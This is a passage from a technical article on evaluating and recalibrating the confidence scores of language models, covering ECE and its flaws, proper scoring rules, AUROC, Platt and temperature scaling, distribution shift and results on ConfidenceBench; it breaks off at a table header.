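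The result of a test of this kind is useful only alongside an estimate of the size of the calibration error, which the test does not measure. No real model is perfectly calibrated, so with enough data every model fails, even one whose scores are off by a harmless 0.005. With little data, a badly calibrated model may pass.

#### Subtracting the luck

Debiased estimators try to remove the part of the measured error that comes from luck. Kumar and colleagues recommend one that meteorologists developed for the squared error. For each group it subtracts an estimate of the variance of the group's accuracy:

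Σ (n_b / N) · [(accuracy_b − confidence_b)² − accuracy_b · (1 − accuracy_b) / (n_b − 1)].

In the example, the sum falls from 0.023 to 0.011, so the root-mean-square error falls from 0.152 to 0.105. The three groups with the lowest confidence now contribute slightly less than zero, because their gaps are no larger than chance would produce. The total can also be negative, which means the test found no sign of miscalibration.

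With the correction, the number of answers needed for an accurate estimate also grows more slowly as groups are added. Kumar and colleagues proved that it grows in proportion to the square root of the number of groups, rather than to the number of groups itself. Going from 25 groups to 100 therefore requires about twice as many answers instead of four times as many.

A similar correction exists for the ordinary ECE. The tester simulates new accuracies around the measured ones, finds how much this raises the ECE on average, and subtracts the increase. In the example the increase is about 0.02, which leaves an ECE of about 0.12. Subtracting the 0.06 that a calibrated model would get by chance would be too much. Chance adds less to the ECE when the real gaps are large, because a real gap of, for example, 0.20 shrinks by chance about as often as it grows.

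Debiasing does not correct for opposite errors that cancel within a group. Roelofs and colleagues found that the debiased estimator was more accurate for perfectly calibrated models, while ECE-sweep was more accurate for miscalibrated ones.

### Measuring without groups

Grouping answers by score also means that a tiny change in scores can make the ECE jump. If groups meet at 0.9 and a score moves from 0.899 to 0.901, the answer changes groups, which changes the gap between confidence and accuracy in both. Smaller groups don't fix this. A model that gives every answer 0.5 and is right half the time has an ECE of 0. If the score of each wrong answer drops to 0.499 and the score of each right answer rises to 0.501, the ECE becomes 0.499 when each exact score is its own group, though no score has moved by more than 0.001. *How Flawed Is ECE?* (Chidambaram, Lee and colleagues, 2024) analyses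 these jumps and proposes a continuous alternative.

Błasiok and Nakkiran's smooth ECE replaces the groups with a moving average. At each point on the scale from 0 to 1, it averages the errors (outcome minus confidence) of all the answers, using a bell curve to give more weight to answers with nearby scores. It then averages the absolute values of these results along the scale, giving more weight to points with more scores nearby.

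The width of the bell curve now affects the result, as the number of groups did before. A wider curve lets more errors cancel, so the result can only fall or stay the same as the width grows. Błasiok and Nakkiran use the only width that equals the resulting error, so the tester doesn't have to choose one. In the example, the errors in all groups are in the same direction, so none cancel and the smooth ECE is 0.14 at any width.

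Smooth ECE is still 0.14 if the middle group is split into scores of 0.72 and 0.78, although the ordinary ECE rises to 0.176. Smooth ECE is designed to approximate how far the scores would have to move to become calibrated, and a small move is enough to cancel opposite errors at 0.72 and 0.78. A tester who needs to distinguish between the two scores, perhaps because a cut-off lies at 0.75, should look at them separately.

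Another measure without groups multiplies the errors of pairs of answers and gives more weight to pairs with similar scores. *A Unifying Theory of Distance from Calibration* (2022) proves that this measure is sound if the weights use the Laplace kernel, which falls off exponentially with the distance between two scores. But with Gaussian weights, the measure can be almost 0 for a model that is clearly miscalibrated. Smooth ECE also uses Gaussian weights, but in a different formula and with a width that adapts to the error, and Błasiok and Nakkiran prove that it is sound.

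These measures solve the problem of arbitrary boundaries. They still contain luck, so they need intervals and enough data like any other.

### Scores piled up on a few values

Language models that state their confidence use few values, much like the model in the example. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, asked six models for a confidence between 0 and 100 on three question sets. Each model's three most common values made up 78% to 92% of its replies. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave a confidence of 100 in 68% of cases and was right in 79% of those. GPT-5.2 most often gave 95, and was right 85% of the time when it did. The preference for round numbers persisted on a scale from 0 to 73, where 77% of GPT-5.2's replies were multiples of five.

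The choice of groups matters more when many answers have the same score. A score of 0.90 lies on the boundary between 0.8–0.9 and 0.9–1.0, and programs differ on which group they put it in. If a third of the answers have that score, this can change the result noticeably. For GPT-5.2 on a set of multiple-choice exam questions, Dai and Wang got an ECE of 0.082 with ten equal-width groups, 0.102 with twenty, and 0.051 with ten equal-size groups, all from the same answers.

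Equal-size groups have to separate answers with identical scores in this example, so the ECE depends on how those answers are split. With five groups of 20, the 40 answers scored 0.95 fill two groups. The ECE is 0.14 if each of these groups has 15 right answers, but 0.16 if the file lists the right answers first, which puts 20 in one group and 10 in the other.

Błasiok and Nakkiran point out that when a model gives only a few distinct scores, each score can be its own group, as in the example. Overconfidence at one score then can't cancel out underconfidence at another, and there are no group boundaries to choose. Scores that occur only a few times still need to be pooled with neighbouring scores.

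The tester can also change how the model reports its confidence. Dai and Wang found that when GPT-5.2 used a scale from 0 to 20, its ECE was almost the same with equal-width groups (0.054) as with equal-size groups (0.048). In *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé (2026) kept the scale from 0 to 100 but calculated the score from the probabilities the model gave to each digit. Suppose a model writes "95" after giving the first digit a 70% chance of being 9 and a 30% chance of being 8, and the second digit a 60% chance of being 5 and a 40% chance of being 0. The tens average 87 and the units average 3, so the score is 90 instead of 95. For Qwen3-32B on four classification tasks, this method raised the number of different scores from at most 12 per task to at least 630, but the average ECE hardly changed,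 from 0.235 to 0.234.

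## Measures that also reward telling right from wrong

A constant score can be perfectly calibrated without helping anyone find the errors. In the example where 68 of 100 answers are right, giving every answer a confidence of 0.68 would lower the ECE from 0.14 to 0. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense warn that a model can push its ECE towards zero by predicting its overall accuracy, and in one test of robot actions a constant score got the lowest ECE. Testers therefore also need measures that depend on how well scores separate right outputs from wrong ones.

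### Proper scoring rules

A scoring rule assigns a penalty to each pair of a confidence and an outcome. The rule is proper if forecasters minimize their expected penalty by reporting what they believe, and strictly proper if every other report has a higher expected penalty. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) gives the general theory, using rewards instead of penalties.

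The Brier score is strictly proper. Suppose an answer is right with probability q and the model reports p. The penalty is (1 − p)² if the answer is right and p² if it is wrong, so on average it is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p²
= (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The second term does not depend on the report, and the first is zero only when p = q.

Some reasonable-looking penalties lack this property. If the penalty is the absolute difference between confidence and outcome, for example, the expected penalty for a model that is right 70% of the time is 0.42 when it reports 0.7 and 0.30 when it reports 1. A developer who chose models by this measure would favour overconfident ones.

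In the example, the model's Brier score is 0.2345. A constant 0.68 again does better, scoring 0.2176, this time because the model is overconfident. Its scores contain some information, but a user who took them at face value would do worse than one who knew only the base rate. If the model had given each group its actual accuracy (0.50, 0.60, 0.65, 0.70 and 0.75), its Brier score would have been 0.2115, slightly better than the constant's. With 100 answers, the difference of 0.017 between the model and the constant has a standard error of about 0.017, so the evidence is weak either way.

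### Splitting the Brier score

Because the Brier score mixes calibration with discrimination, a lower value does not necessarily mean better calibration. The meteorologist Allan Murphy showed in 1973 how to separate the parts:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty.

- Reliability is Σ (n_b / N) · (confidence_b − accuracy_b)², the average squared gap on the reliability diagram. Despite the name, lower is better.
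- Resolution is Σ (n_b / N) · (accuracy_b − base rate)², which is large when some groups are right much more often than others. Higher is better.
- Uncertainty is base rate · (1 − base rate), the Brier score of a constant equal to the base rate.

The formula follows from the algebra above. Within a group, the average penalty is the squared gap plus accuracy · (1 − accuracy), and the average of that last term over the groups is uncertainty minus resolution. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) works through the steps and shows that resolution is the variance the scores would have after perfect recalibration, when each score is replaced with the accuracy observed at that score.

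For the example,

0.0230 − 0.0061 + 0.2176 = 0.2345.

The model scores worse than the constant because its reliability term is almost four times its resolution. More than half of the resolution comes from the ten answers scored 0.55, of which five were right. Even this small resolution may be due to chance. If the scores had no relation to correctness, five groups of these sizes would still differ in accuracy, and the resolution would average about 0.0087.

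The decomposition is exact only when all the scores in each group are the same. Xi and colleagues used ten equal-width groups. The three terms matched the Brier score to within 0.001 for their probe, but were off by 0.003 to 0.006 for stated confidence, which varied more within groups. Groups can also be too small to separate the terms usefully. Lane points out that if every output has a distinct score, and so its own group, resolution and uncertainty cancel and reliability equals the whole Brier score. In *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025) avoid choosing groups by fitting a step-shaped curve that never falls as the score rises. The calibration part is then the improvement from replacing the scores with that curve.

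### The log score

The log score is also strictly proper. Its penalty is −ln(c) when an answer with confidence c is right and −ln(1 − c) when it is wrong. It differs from the Brier score mainly in how it treats confident mistakes:

| Confidence in a wrong answer | Brier penalty | Log penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.81 | 2.30 |
| 0.999 | 0.998 | 6.91 |
| 1 | 1 | infinite |

Raising the confidence in a wrong answer from 0.9 to 0.999 increases the Brier penalty by less than a quarter but triples the log penalty. The log score therefore suits uses in which a system treats 0.999 very differently from 0.9, for example by acting without any check. In the main example the log score is 0.724 for the model and 0.627 for the constant, so the constant scores better under both rules.

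The log score's penalty is also unlimited, so one data point can have a large effect on the result, as Lane notes. Lane adds that some test sets contain wrong labels, and a model that is rightly certain of an answer gets a huge penalty when the label is wrong. A language model that states 100% confidence and is wrong even once has an infinite log score. Testers usually cap the confidence to prevent this, but the choice of cap affects the result. The penalty for a fully confident wrong answer is 4.6 with a cap of 0.99 and 6.9 with a cap of 0.999. The Brier score is usually the safer choice for stated confidence.

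### AUROC

AUROC measures discrimination alone. The example has 68 right answers and 32 wrong ones, which make 68 × 32 = 2,176 pairs. The right answer has the higher score in 1,031 pairs, the two tie in 524, and the wrong answer has the higher score in 621. Ties count half, so

AUROC = (1,031 + 262) / 2,176 = 0.594.

With so few answers the standard error is about 0.06, so the result is less than two standard errors above chance.

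AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so squaring them all would leave it at 0.594. A high AUROC therefore doesn't show that the scores can be read as probabilities. But a low AUROC is harder to fix than a high ECE, because recalibrating with a curve that rises everywhere keeps the answers in the same order and so can't raise the AUROC.

AUROC also doesn't measure how often the model is right. A model with an accuracy of 0.6 and an AUROC of 0.9 may well let more errors through than one with an accuracy of 0.9 and an AUROC of 0.7, because it makes four times as many errors to begin with.

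### Error against the share accepted

A user who plans to accept high-scoring answers and check the rest can plot the error rate among accepted answers against the share accepted. In the example:

| Lowest score accepted | Share accepted | Errors among accepted answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 40% | 25% |
| 0.85 | 60% | 27% |
| 0.75 | 80% | 29% |
| 0.65 | 90% | 30% |
| 0.55 | 100% | 32% |

The curve is almost flat, so being selective hardly helps. With a perfect ranking, the user could accept 68% of the answers without any errors.

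Researchers often summarise the curve by the area under it. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub, Bungert and colleagues, 2024) shows that this area gives too much weight to the most confident errors. If the top-ranked answer is wrong, the error rate starts at 100%, then falls to 50%, 33% and so on as the user accepts more correct answers. In a test of 100 answers, that error adds 0.052 to the area, while an error ranked 50th adds only 0.007. On a set of small photographs, a few confident errors on ambiguous or wrongly labelled images gave a better area to a system that was worse in both accuracy and ranking.

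Traub and colleagues instead divide the number of accepted errors by the number of all answers, accepted or not. An error ranked first then counts about twice as much as one ranked 50th. The area under the new curve is

(1 − AUROC) · accuracy · (1 − accuracy) + ½ · (1 − accuracy)².

The new area is the share of all answers that are both accepted and wrong, averaged over every possible acceptance rate. In the example it is 0.140, compared with 0.160 for a random ranking and 0.051 for a perfect one. Traub and colleagues compared 13 confidence scores on six image datasets and found that switching to the new area changed the top three scores on five of the datasets.

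A user with a fixed accuracy target needs only one point on the curve, the share of answers the system can accept while meeting that target. In *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models*, Alves and Vermeersch (2026) measured this share alongside the other metrics. They used 10,705 answers from Gemma 2, an open model with 2 billion parameters, and 81% of the answers were right. Almost all the questions came with a passage that contained the answer.

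| Score | ECE | AUROC | Brier score | Brier score after recalibration | Share accepted at 95% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on activations | 0.22 | 0.88 | 0.16 | 0.09 | 62.1% |
| Token probability | 0.11 | 0.80 | 0.13 | 0.10 | 15.4% |
| Laya (a separate verifier) | 0.07 | 0.74 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.2% |
| Stated confidence | 0.07 | 0.57 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.0% |
| Constant at the base rate | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.0% |

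ECE ranks the constant first and the probe last. The probe's raw Brier score only ties with the constant's because its large reliability error (0.07) nearly cancels its high resolution (0.064). After Alves and Vermeersch recalibrated every score, the probe had the best Brier score as well. AUROC puts the scores in the right order but doesn't show how much they differ among the highest-ranked answers. Token probability's AUROC is only 0.08 below the probe's, yet it lets the system accept only a quarter as many answers.

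The probe had the advantage of training on graded answers of the same kind. The model was right 65% of the time on six question sets that were not used to train the probe. On these sets, the probe's scores could be used to accept 20.7% of the answers at 95% accuracy, compared with at most 0.4% for any other score.

Stated confidence failed partly because it took only eight different values. *The Score Granularity Gap in Black-Box LLM Classification* (2026) notes more generally that a score with four values allows only four cut-offs, and that recalibration cannot add more.

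### Comparing scores from different tasks

A model that is always 100% confident has an ECE and a Brier score of 0.05 on an easy task where it is right 95% of the time. On a hard task where it is right half the time, both are 0.5. Its confidence is the same on both tasks, so the tenfold difference comes entirely from the base rate. Scores can also look good when correct answers are rare. Qwen3-14B answered only 6.6% of SimpleQA questions correctly in the study by Xi and colleagues. A constant confidence of 0.066 would give it a Brier score of 0.06, which would look excellent next to most results on easier questions.

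Gneiting and Raftery say that scores are directly comparable only when they refer to exactly the same set of cases. Meteorologists deal with differences between places and seasons by using a skill score, which compares the forecast with a simple reference forecast. With a constant at the base rate as the reference, the Brier skill score is

1 − Brier score / (base rate · (1 − base rate)).

It is 1 for perfect forecasts, 0 for forecasts as good as the constant one, and negative for worse ones. The example gives 1 − 0.2345 / 0.2176 = −0.08.

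For AI systems the base rate is the model's own accuracy, so the problem arises even when two models answer the same questions. *Confidence Bench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues, 2026) asked 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions and ranked them by the Brier score of their stated confidence. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both scored 0.103, but Claude's accuracy was 76.0% and Gemini's was 82.7%. Measured against a constant confidence equal to each model's accuracy, Claude's skill score is about 0.44 and Gemini's is about 0.28. Gemini gave more right answers, but Claude's confidence added more to what a user would know from its accuracy alone.

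ffrench-Constant and colleagues also compared the models with a guesser who picks one of the four options at random and reports 25%. The guesser's expected Brier score is 0.1875, and five models did worse. One was Claude Opus 4.1, with 0.191. But it was right 67.3% of the time, so a constant at its own accuracy would have scored 0.220, and its skill score is 0.13. Its confidence did carry information. The guesser has a good Brier score only because it can be fairly sure that it is wrong.

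The skill score corrects for what a constant confidence could achieve, but it doesn't make tasks fully comparable. The model that is always certain has a skill score of −0.05 on the easy task and −1 on the hard one. Errors may also be easier to spot in one task than in another, whatever the base rates. Gneiting and Raftery note that skill scores are generally not proper, even when the underlying rule is. For the Brier skill score, however, Murphy showed that the benefit of dishonest forecasts becomes negligible as the number of forecasts grows. Taking the base rate from the test answers, as in the example, also gives the constant an unfair advantage. With a small test, it is better to estimate the base rate from separate data.

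### Measuring at the cut-off that matters

Flores and colleagues explain that the Brier score averages the losses from wrong decisions over every cut-off from 0 to 1, with equal weight on each, and that the log score does the same but gives more weight to cut-offs near 0 and 1. Most systems, however, use one cut-off or a narrow range.

If a wrong action loses L times what a right one gains, the cut-off is L / (1 + L). This gives 0.9 in the earlier case, where a right action gained 1 unit and a wrong one lost 9. If the wrong action lost 4 instead, the cut-off would be 0.8.

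A user who applied this rule in the example would act on the 60 answers scored 0.85 or 0.95. Of these, 44 are right and 16 are wrong, for a total of 44 − 64 = −20. With calibrated scores, or with the constant 0.68, the user would act on none of them and lose nothing. The overconfidence at 0.55, 0.65 and 0.75 does no harm, because those answers are below the cut-off either way. A small calibration error matters only close to 0.8, where it can move an answer to the wrong side of the cut-off. Further away, only a large error does harm, such as the gap of 0.20 at 0.95.

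When the cut-off is uncertain but lies within a known range, Flores and colleagues average the loss over that range only. The tester moves every score outside the range to the nearest end of the range, computes the Brier score, and subtracts the value that perfect predictions would get after the same treatment. Dividing by the width of the range puts the results for different ranges on the same scale. They applied this to models that predict breast cancer, for which guidelines recommend preventive treatment above a risk threshold between 1.66% and 3%. The model with the worst ordinary Brier score (0.0415, against 0.0263 for the others) was the best within that range. A related plot, the Brier curve, shows the loss at each cut-off, and *Evaluating utility of clinical prediction models* (2025) uses it to find where poor calibration is most harmful.

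A language model can also apply the cut-off itself. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proposes that test instructions state a confidence threshold t, with 1 point for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and a penalty of t / (1 − t) for a wrong answer. For t = 0.8 the penalty is 4. Ordinary grading has no penalty, so guessing always scores at least as well as abstaining. But a model may not act on its own confidence. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) raised the penalty for wrong answers on three question sets. The models' stated confidence stayed about as well calibrated as before, but they did not use it to decide when to abstain. Applying the cut-off in the surrounding software is therefore safer, as is measuring the model's decisions separately from its scores.

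### The figures to report

No single figure covers calibration, discrimination and usefulness for a decision. A short table can cover all three, with a margin of error for each measured value:

| Figure | Value in the example | Reason to report it |
|---|---|---|
| Number of outputs and base rate | 100 and 0.68 | Readers need both to interpret the other figures |
| Average confidence minus accuracy | +0.14 | Shows whether the model is overconfident or underconfident overall |
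| ECE, with its formula and a reliability diagram | 0.14 | Shows how far the scores are from probabilities, and in which part of the range |
| Brier score, next to that of a constant at the base rate | 0.2345 and 0.2176 | Shows whether the scores, taken at face value, are better than knowing only the base rate |
| AUROC | 0.594 | Measures the ranking, which ordinary recalibration does not improve |
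| Share accepted at the planned cut-off, and errors among those outputs | 60% and 27% (cut-off 0.8) | Shows what will happen when the system uses the score |

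## Correcting a miscalibrated score and testing it again

Recalibration uses graded outputs to fit a function, or map, that turns raw scores into better calibrated ones. The outputs stay the same, whereas training a model to state calibrated confidence changes the model itself. The simplest map for the 100 answers in the example replaces each score with the accuracy observed at that score. The last two columns show the results of two smoother maps, Platt scaling and temperature scaling.

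| Raw score | Answers | Observed accuracy | Platt scaling | Temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 10 | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.52 |
| 0.65 | 10 | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.56 |
| 0.75 | 20 | 0.65 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| 0.85 | 20 | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| 0.95 | 40 | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.77 |

Using the observed accuracies as scores lowers the ECE from 0.14 to 0 and the Brier score from 0.2345 to 0.2115. AUROC stays at 0.594 because the answers are still in the same order.

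The ECE is 0 only because the test uses the same answers as the fit. Suppose a model's true accuracies at the five scores are those in the table. Fitting this kind of map on 100 of the model's answers and testing it on another 100 would give an ECE of about 0.11 on average. About 0.08 of that comes from chance variation in the test answers, which would appear even with a perfect map. The rest arises because the map also fits the chance variation in the first 100 answers.

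### Splitting the data

The tester therefore fits the map on one part of the labelled data and computes the ECE, Brier score and AUROC on the other, before and after the correction. Related items, such as attempts at the same question or movements from the same robot episode, must go in the same part, or the test is too easy.

When labels are scarce, the tester can divide the data into five parts, fit the map on four, apply it to the fifth, and repeat until each part has been held out once. Khan and Misri (2026), in *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon*, did this with 1,065 questions for Laya, a model that gives a probability to each option in a list. They fitted separate maps for four groups of questions and averaged the groups' ECEs. With two flexible methods, histogram binning and isotonic regression, the average ECE was 0.000 on the data used to fit the maps, but 0.059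 and 0.108, respectively, on the held-out parts.

Testing on a random split can still underestimate calibration error. When Khan and Misri applied temperature scaling, the average ECE was 0.073 on random held-out parts and 0.099 when they held out one of their seven question sets at a time. The higher figure is the better guide to new questions, because random splits put near-duplicates in both the fitting and test data.

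*CalArena* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2026) recommends judging a correction by how much it lowers the Brier score, since even a constant score can have a low ECE. A map that uses only the scores can't add information about which outputs are right, so any drop in the expected Brier score must come from better calibration. If the map removes useful differences between scores, that loss raises the Brier score.

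### Platt scaling and temperature scaling

Platt scaling, which John Platt introduced in 1999, has two parameters. It works on the log odds of a score, logit(c) = ln(c / (1 − c)), and converts the result back to a probability:

new score = σ(a · logit(c) + b), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

The tester chooses the a and b that give the lowest log score on the fitting data. A value of a between 0 and 1 compresses the differences between scores, and b moves all of them up or down. For the 100 answers, the best fit is a = 0.34 and b = 0.16. A score of 0.95 has log odds of ln 19 = 2.94, so the new score is

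σ(0.34 × 2.94 + 0.16) = σ(1.16) = 0.76.

On the same answers, this lowers the ECE to 0.02.

Platt scaling also works on verifier scores. In *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning*, Polat, Kurban and colleagues (2026) checked language models' claims against databases and scored each output by the share of its claims that passed. Platt scaling fitted on half the data reduced that score's ECE from 0.093 to 0.060.

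Temperature scaling divides the logits for all the options by a single parameter, T, before the softmax. For a single confidence score c, the equivalent is σ(logit(c) / T), which is Platt scaling with b = 0. A T above 1 lowers high confidence. The best T for the 100 answers is about 2.46, which turns a confidence of 0.95 into σ(2.94 / 2.46) = 0.77.

Guo and colleagues found temperature scaling surprisingly effective for image classifiers. It reduced ResNet-110's ECE on CIFAR-100 from 16.53% to 1.26%. Matrix scaling, which fits about 10,000 parameters for 100 classes, raised it to 25.49% because 5,000 images were far too few to fit that many parameters.

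Temperature scaling fails when a model states high confidence but is usually wrong, because dividing the log odds by a positive number can't move a score from above 0.5 to below it. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (Shen, 2026) tested the stated confidence of 11 small models on two sets of multiple-choice questions. Gemma3-1B was right on 25.5% of the science questions and had an ECE of 0.687. The best temperature reduced the ECE only to 0.262. Platt scaling reduced it to 0.030, because the constant b that it adds to the log odds can move scores below 0.5.

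### What the fitted map reveals

If a two-parameter map removes the calibration gap and the corrected scores still separate right answers from wrong ones, the original score was informative but on the wrong scale. The second condition is needed because a map can shrink the gap even when the score hardly separates right answers from wrong ones. On the science questions, Gemma3-1B's AUROC was 0.516, barely above chance, yet Platt scaling removed most of the gap by giving every answer a score close to the model's overall accuracy.

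The slope a helps distinguish the two cases. When it is near 0, the corrected score hardly depends on the original one. In the example, the slope of 0.34 has a standard error of about 0.22, so 100 answers are too few to show that the score is informative. If a large gap remains after Platt scaling, the relation between score and accuracy may not have the shape that Platt scaling assumes, or the fitted map may not carry over to the test data.

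A strictly increasing map from old scores to new ones preserves their ranking, so AUROC stays the same. For any cut-off on the new scores, some cut-off on the old scores selects the same answers. Temperature scaling with three or more options is a partial exception. It never changes which option comes first for a question, but the new confidence depends on the probabilities of all the options, so the ranking of answers across questions can change.

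### Histogram binning and isotonic regression

Histogram binning divides the scores into groups and replaces each score with its group's accuracy in the fitting data, as in the first map for the 100 answers. It can correct a gap of any shape between score and accuracy, but every group needs enough answers. Kumar and colleagues showed that the number of labelled answers needed to reach a given calibration error grows in proportion to the number of groups. Platt scaling can use fewer labelled answers if its curve has roughly the right shape.

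Isotonic regression forms its own groups so that accuracy never falls as the score rises. Suppose again that, of the 20 answers in the example's middle group, ten have a score of 0.72 and ten have a score of 0.78, and that nine of the first ten are right but only four of the second ten. Histogram binning with a group for each score would map 0.72 to 0.90 and 0.78 to 0.40. Isotonic regression merges the two groups and maps both scores to 0.65.

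Merging different scores creates ties, so the user has fewer cut-offs to choose from. In Shen's tests, isotonic regression reduced the number of distinct confidence values from an average of 20.2 to 5.3, and sometimes to one.

Khan and Misri measured how many labelled questions per group each method needed to bring the average ECE below 65% of its original value. Temperature scaling needed 10, Platt scaling 20, histogram binning 40 and isotonic regression 80. With 320 labelled questions per group, Platt scaling did best. Its average ECE was 0.046, compared with 0.078 for temperature scaling.

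Researchers disagree about how much the choice of method matters when labels are plentiful. Berta and colleagues compared dozens of methods in nearly 2,000 experiments on tables and images, none involving language models, and found that smooth curves such as Platt scaling beat histogram binning and ordinary isotonic regression on the Brier score. For language models that revise code, *Fine-grained Approaches for Confidence Calibration of LLMs in Automated Code Revision* (2026) reports that the same three methods differed by only 0.01 to 0.03 in ECE with large fitting sets, while temperature scaling was generally ineffective. Platt scaling is a sensible first choice, especially with only a few dozen labels.

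### When the correction stops working

A map is valid only while the relation between scores and correctness stays the same. One common reason it changes is a shift in the base rate, the share of answers that are right. In the example, 30 of the 68 right answers and 10 of the 32 wrong ones scored 0.95, so the corrected score is 30/40 = 0.75. Suppose the model now gets harder questions and only 40 of 100 answers are right, but right and wrong answers are each as likely to score 0.95 as before. Then, on average, 40 × 30/68 = 17.6 right answers and 60 × 10/32 = 18.8 wrong ones have that score. The chance that such an answer is right falls to 17.6/36.4 = 0.48.

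Bayes' rule gives the same result in odds, meaning the probability of being right divided by the probability of being wrong:

new odds = old odds × (new base odds / old base odds)
= 3 × (0.667 / 2.125) = 0.94,

which is a probability of 0.48. In Platt scaling, this kind of shift leaves a unchanged and adds ln(new base odds / old base odds) to b.

*From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* (Ma, Schell and colleagues, 2026) fitted Platt scaling to P(True) on sets of mathematics problems. Llama-3.1-8B answered 82.4% of an easier set correctly and 35.0% of a harder one. Between the easier set and the harder one, the slope hardly changed, from 0.53 to 0.57, but the intercept b fell by 2.22, from 0.48 to −1.74. Bayes' rule predicts a drop of 2.16 from the change in accuracy alone. For Qwen3-8B, however, b fell by 2.92, when the predicted drop was only 1.68. The prediction assumes that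 the distribution of scores for right answers and the distribution for wrong answers both stay the same, but a new task can change those too.

A calibration map fitted on one task or model can help or harm on another. Ma and colleagues fitted isotonic regression to the average probability of Llama's answer tokens on the easier problems, and it lowered the ECE on the harder ones by 0.209. A map fitted on the harder problems raised the ECE on the easier ones by 0.189. When they fitted a map to a Qwen model and applied it to Llama on the same easier problems, the ECE rose by 0.458. A new version of a model may behave like a different model, so it needs its own test.

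Shen found that the best temperature for Qwen2.5-7B was 0.97 on science questions but 8.94 on TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit common misconceptions. With cut-offs chosen on the science questions to keep errors below 20%, all five models tested exceeded that limit on TruthfulQA.

Changing the prompt can reverse the direction of the error, as it did for Kim and Kang's token probabilities, so a correction fitted under one prompt could make the scores worse under another. Users should store each correction with the model version, prompt and task it was fitted for, and test it on newly labelled outputs when any of these changes.

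The new sample can be fairly small. Ma and colleagues found substantial improvements with 50 labelled answers, although easier tasks needed more. A model that is right 94% of the time makes only about three errors in 50 answers, which give little evidence about how it scores its mistakes.

### Opposite errors in different groups

An average over all outputs can hide large errors. Laya's ECE over all 1,065 questions was 0.073. But on questions with 11 or more options, its confidence was 0.22 too high on average, and on choice questions with three to five options, it was 0.05 too low. When Khan and Misri used one temperature for all the questions, the overall ECE rose to 0.173 because the two groups needed opposite corrections. Using a separate temperature for each group reduced the ECE to 0.039 on held-out data.

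Separate maps can also improve the ranking across groups, since two answers with the same raw score can get different corrected scores. With a cut-off chosen for a 10% error rate, Laya could answer 6.9% of the questions using its original scores and 46.3% using the corrected ones. Keeping the original scores but choosing a separate cut-off for each group gave 45.4%, so nearly all the improvement came from treating the groups separately.

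Even these groups hid opposite errors. Among questions with three to five options, confidence was 0.22 too low on Japanese items and 0.15 too high on Arabic ones. Detommaso, Bertran and colleagues (2024), in *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs*, seek calibration in many overlapping groups at once. For every group G and score c, they want

P(Y = 1 | C = c, output in G) = c.

One of their algorithms finds the combination of group and score range that contributes most to the error, shifts those scores to match the observed accuracy, and repeats. They form groups by clustering similar prompts, or by asking the language model yes-or-no questions about each prompt. Some combinations contain few examples, so the algorithm can fit chance variation instead of real differences. Khan and Misri calculated that even perfectly calibrated scores could have an ECE of up to about 0.20 in their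 smallest group of 25 questions.

### What conformal prediction guarantees

Conformal prediction gives a set of possible answers instead of a probability for one answer. To aim for 90% coverage on multiple-choice questions, a tester can take 99 labelled questions, list the probability the model gave the correct option in each, and find the tenth-lowest. For a new question, the set contains every option with at least that probability. It will include the correct option at least 90% of the time on average, however badly calibrated the probabilities are.

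The guarantee requires exchangeable data, meaning that the new question could just as well have been any of the labelled ones. It can fail on a new task or when the base rate changes. It also holds only on average, so coverage could be 98% on easy questions and 82% on hard ones, and sets with a single option may not be right 90% of the time. A calibrated probability of 0.9, by contrast, refers to the outputs that receive that score, so a user can compare it with the threshold for acting.

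## Testing confidence in discrete answers

Short answers are the simplest outputs to test, because a grader can usually mark them right or wrong. In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues found that larger language models were well calibrated on multiple-choice and true/false questions in a suitable format, although P(IK) was less well calibrated on new tasks. Developers then began training chat assistants on human ratings, which tended to make their token probabilities less well calibrated. In *Just Ask for Calibration* (2023), Tian, Mitchell and colleagues asked five chat models to state their confidence instead, and found that it was often better calibrated than the probabilities of their answers. On trivia questions, GPT-4's stated confidence had an ECE of 0.024, compared with 0.078 for its answer probabilities. Many of the models did not provide token probabilities, so Tian and colleagues estimated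 them from ten samples per question, which means they were comparing stated confidence with agreement among samples. Stated confidence was still poorly calibrated on TruthfulQA, where GPT-4's ECE was 0.350.

Many leading models now reason at length before they answer, which makes token probability harder to use. The answer often appears in the reasoning before the model gives it, so the final answer gets a high probability whether it is right or wrong. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem when they compared token probability with stated confidence. Most of the recent tests of leading models therefore use stated confidence, and researchers have begun training models to state it more accurately.

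### Leading models on ConfidenceBench

ConfidenceBench, by ffrench-Constant and colleagues, has 200 questions in four groups of 50. One group needs spatial reasoning, such as working out where a marble ends up when someone turns over a mug with a hole in the bottom. Another consists of calculations in which a single rounding error leads to a wrong option. The third group's questions ask for a particular word in a well-known book, and the fourth group's ask for facts unavailable to a model, such as the colour of a kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. ffrench-Constant wrote the questions himself and keeps them private to keep them out of training data.

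Each of the 15 models answered every question three times and gave a probability from 0 to 100, with 25 defined in the prompt as a random guess among the four options. A volunteer with internet access answered the same questions and had one minute for each.

Five models had a worse Brier score than a random guesser, but a fairer baseline is a constant confidence equal to the model's own accuracy. The table shows this comparison for those five models, the two best models and the volunteer.

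| | Accuracy | Brier score | Brier score of the constant | Skill score |
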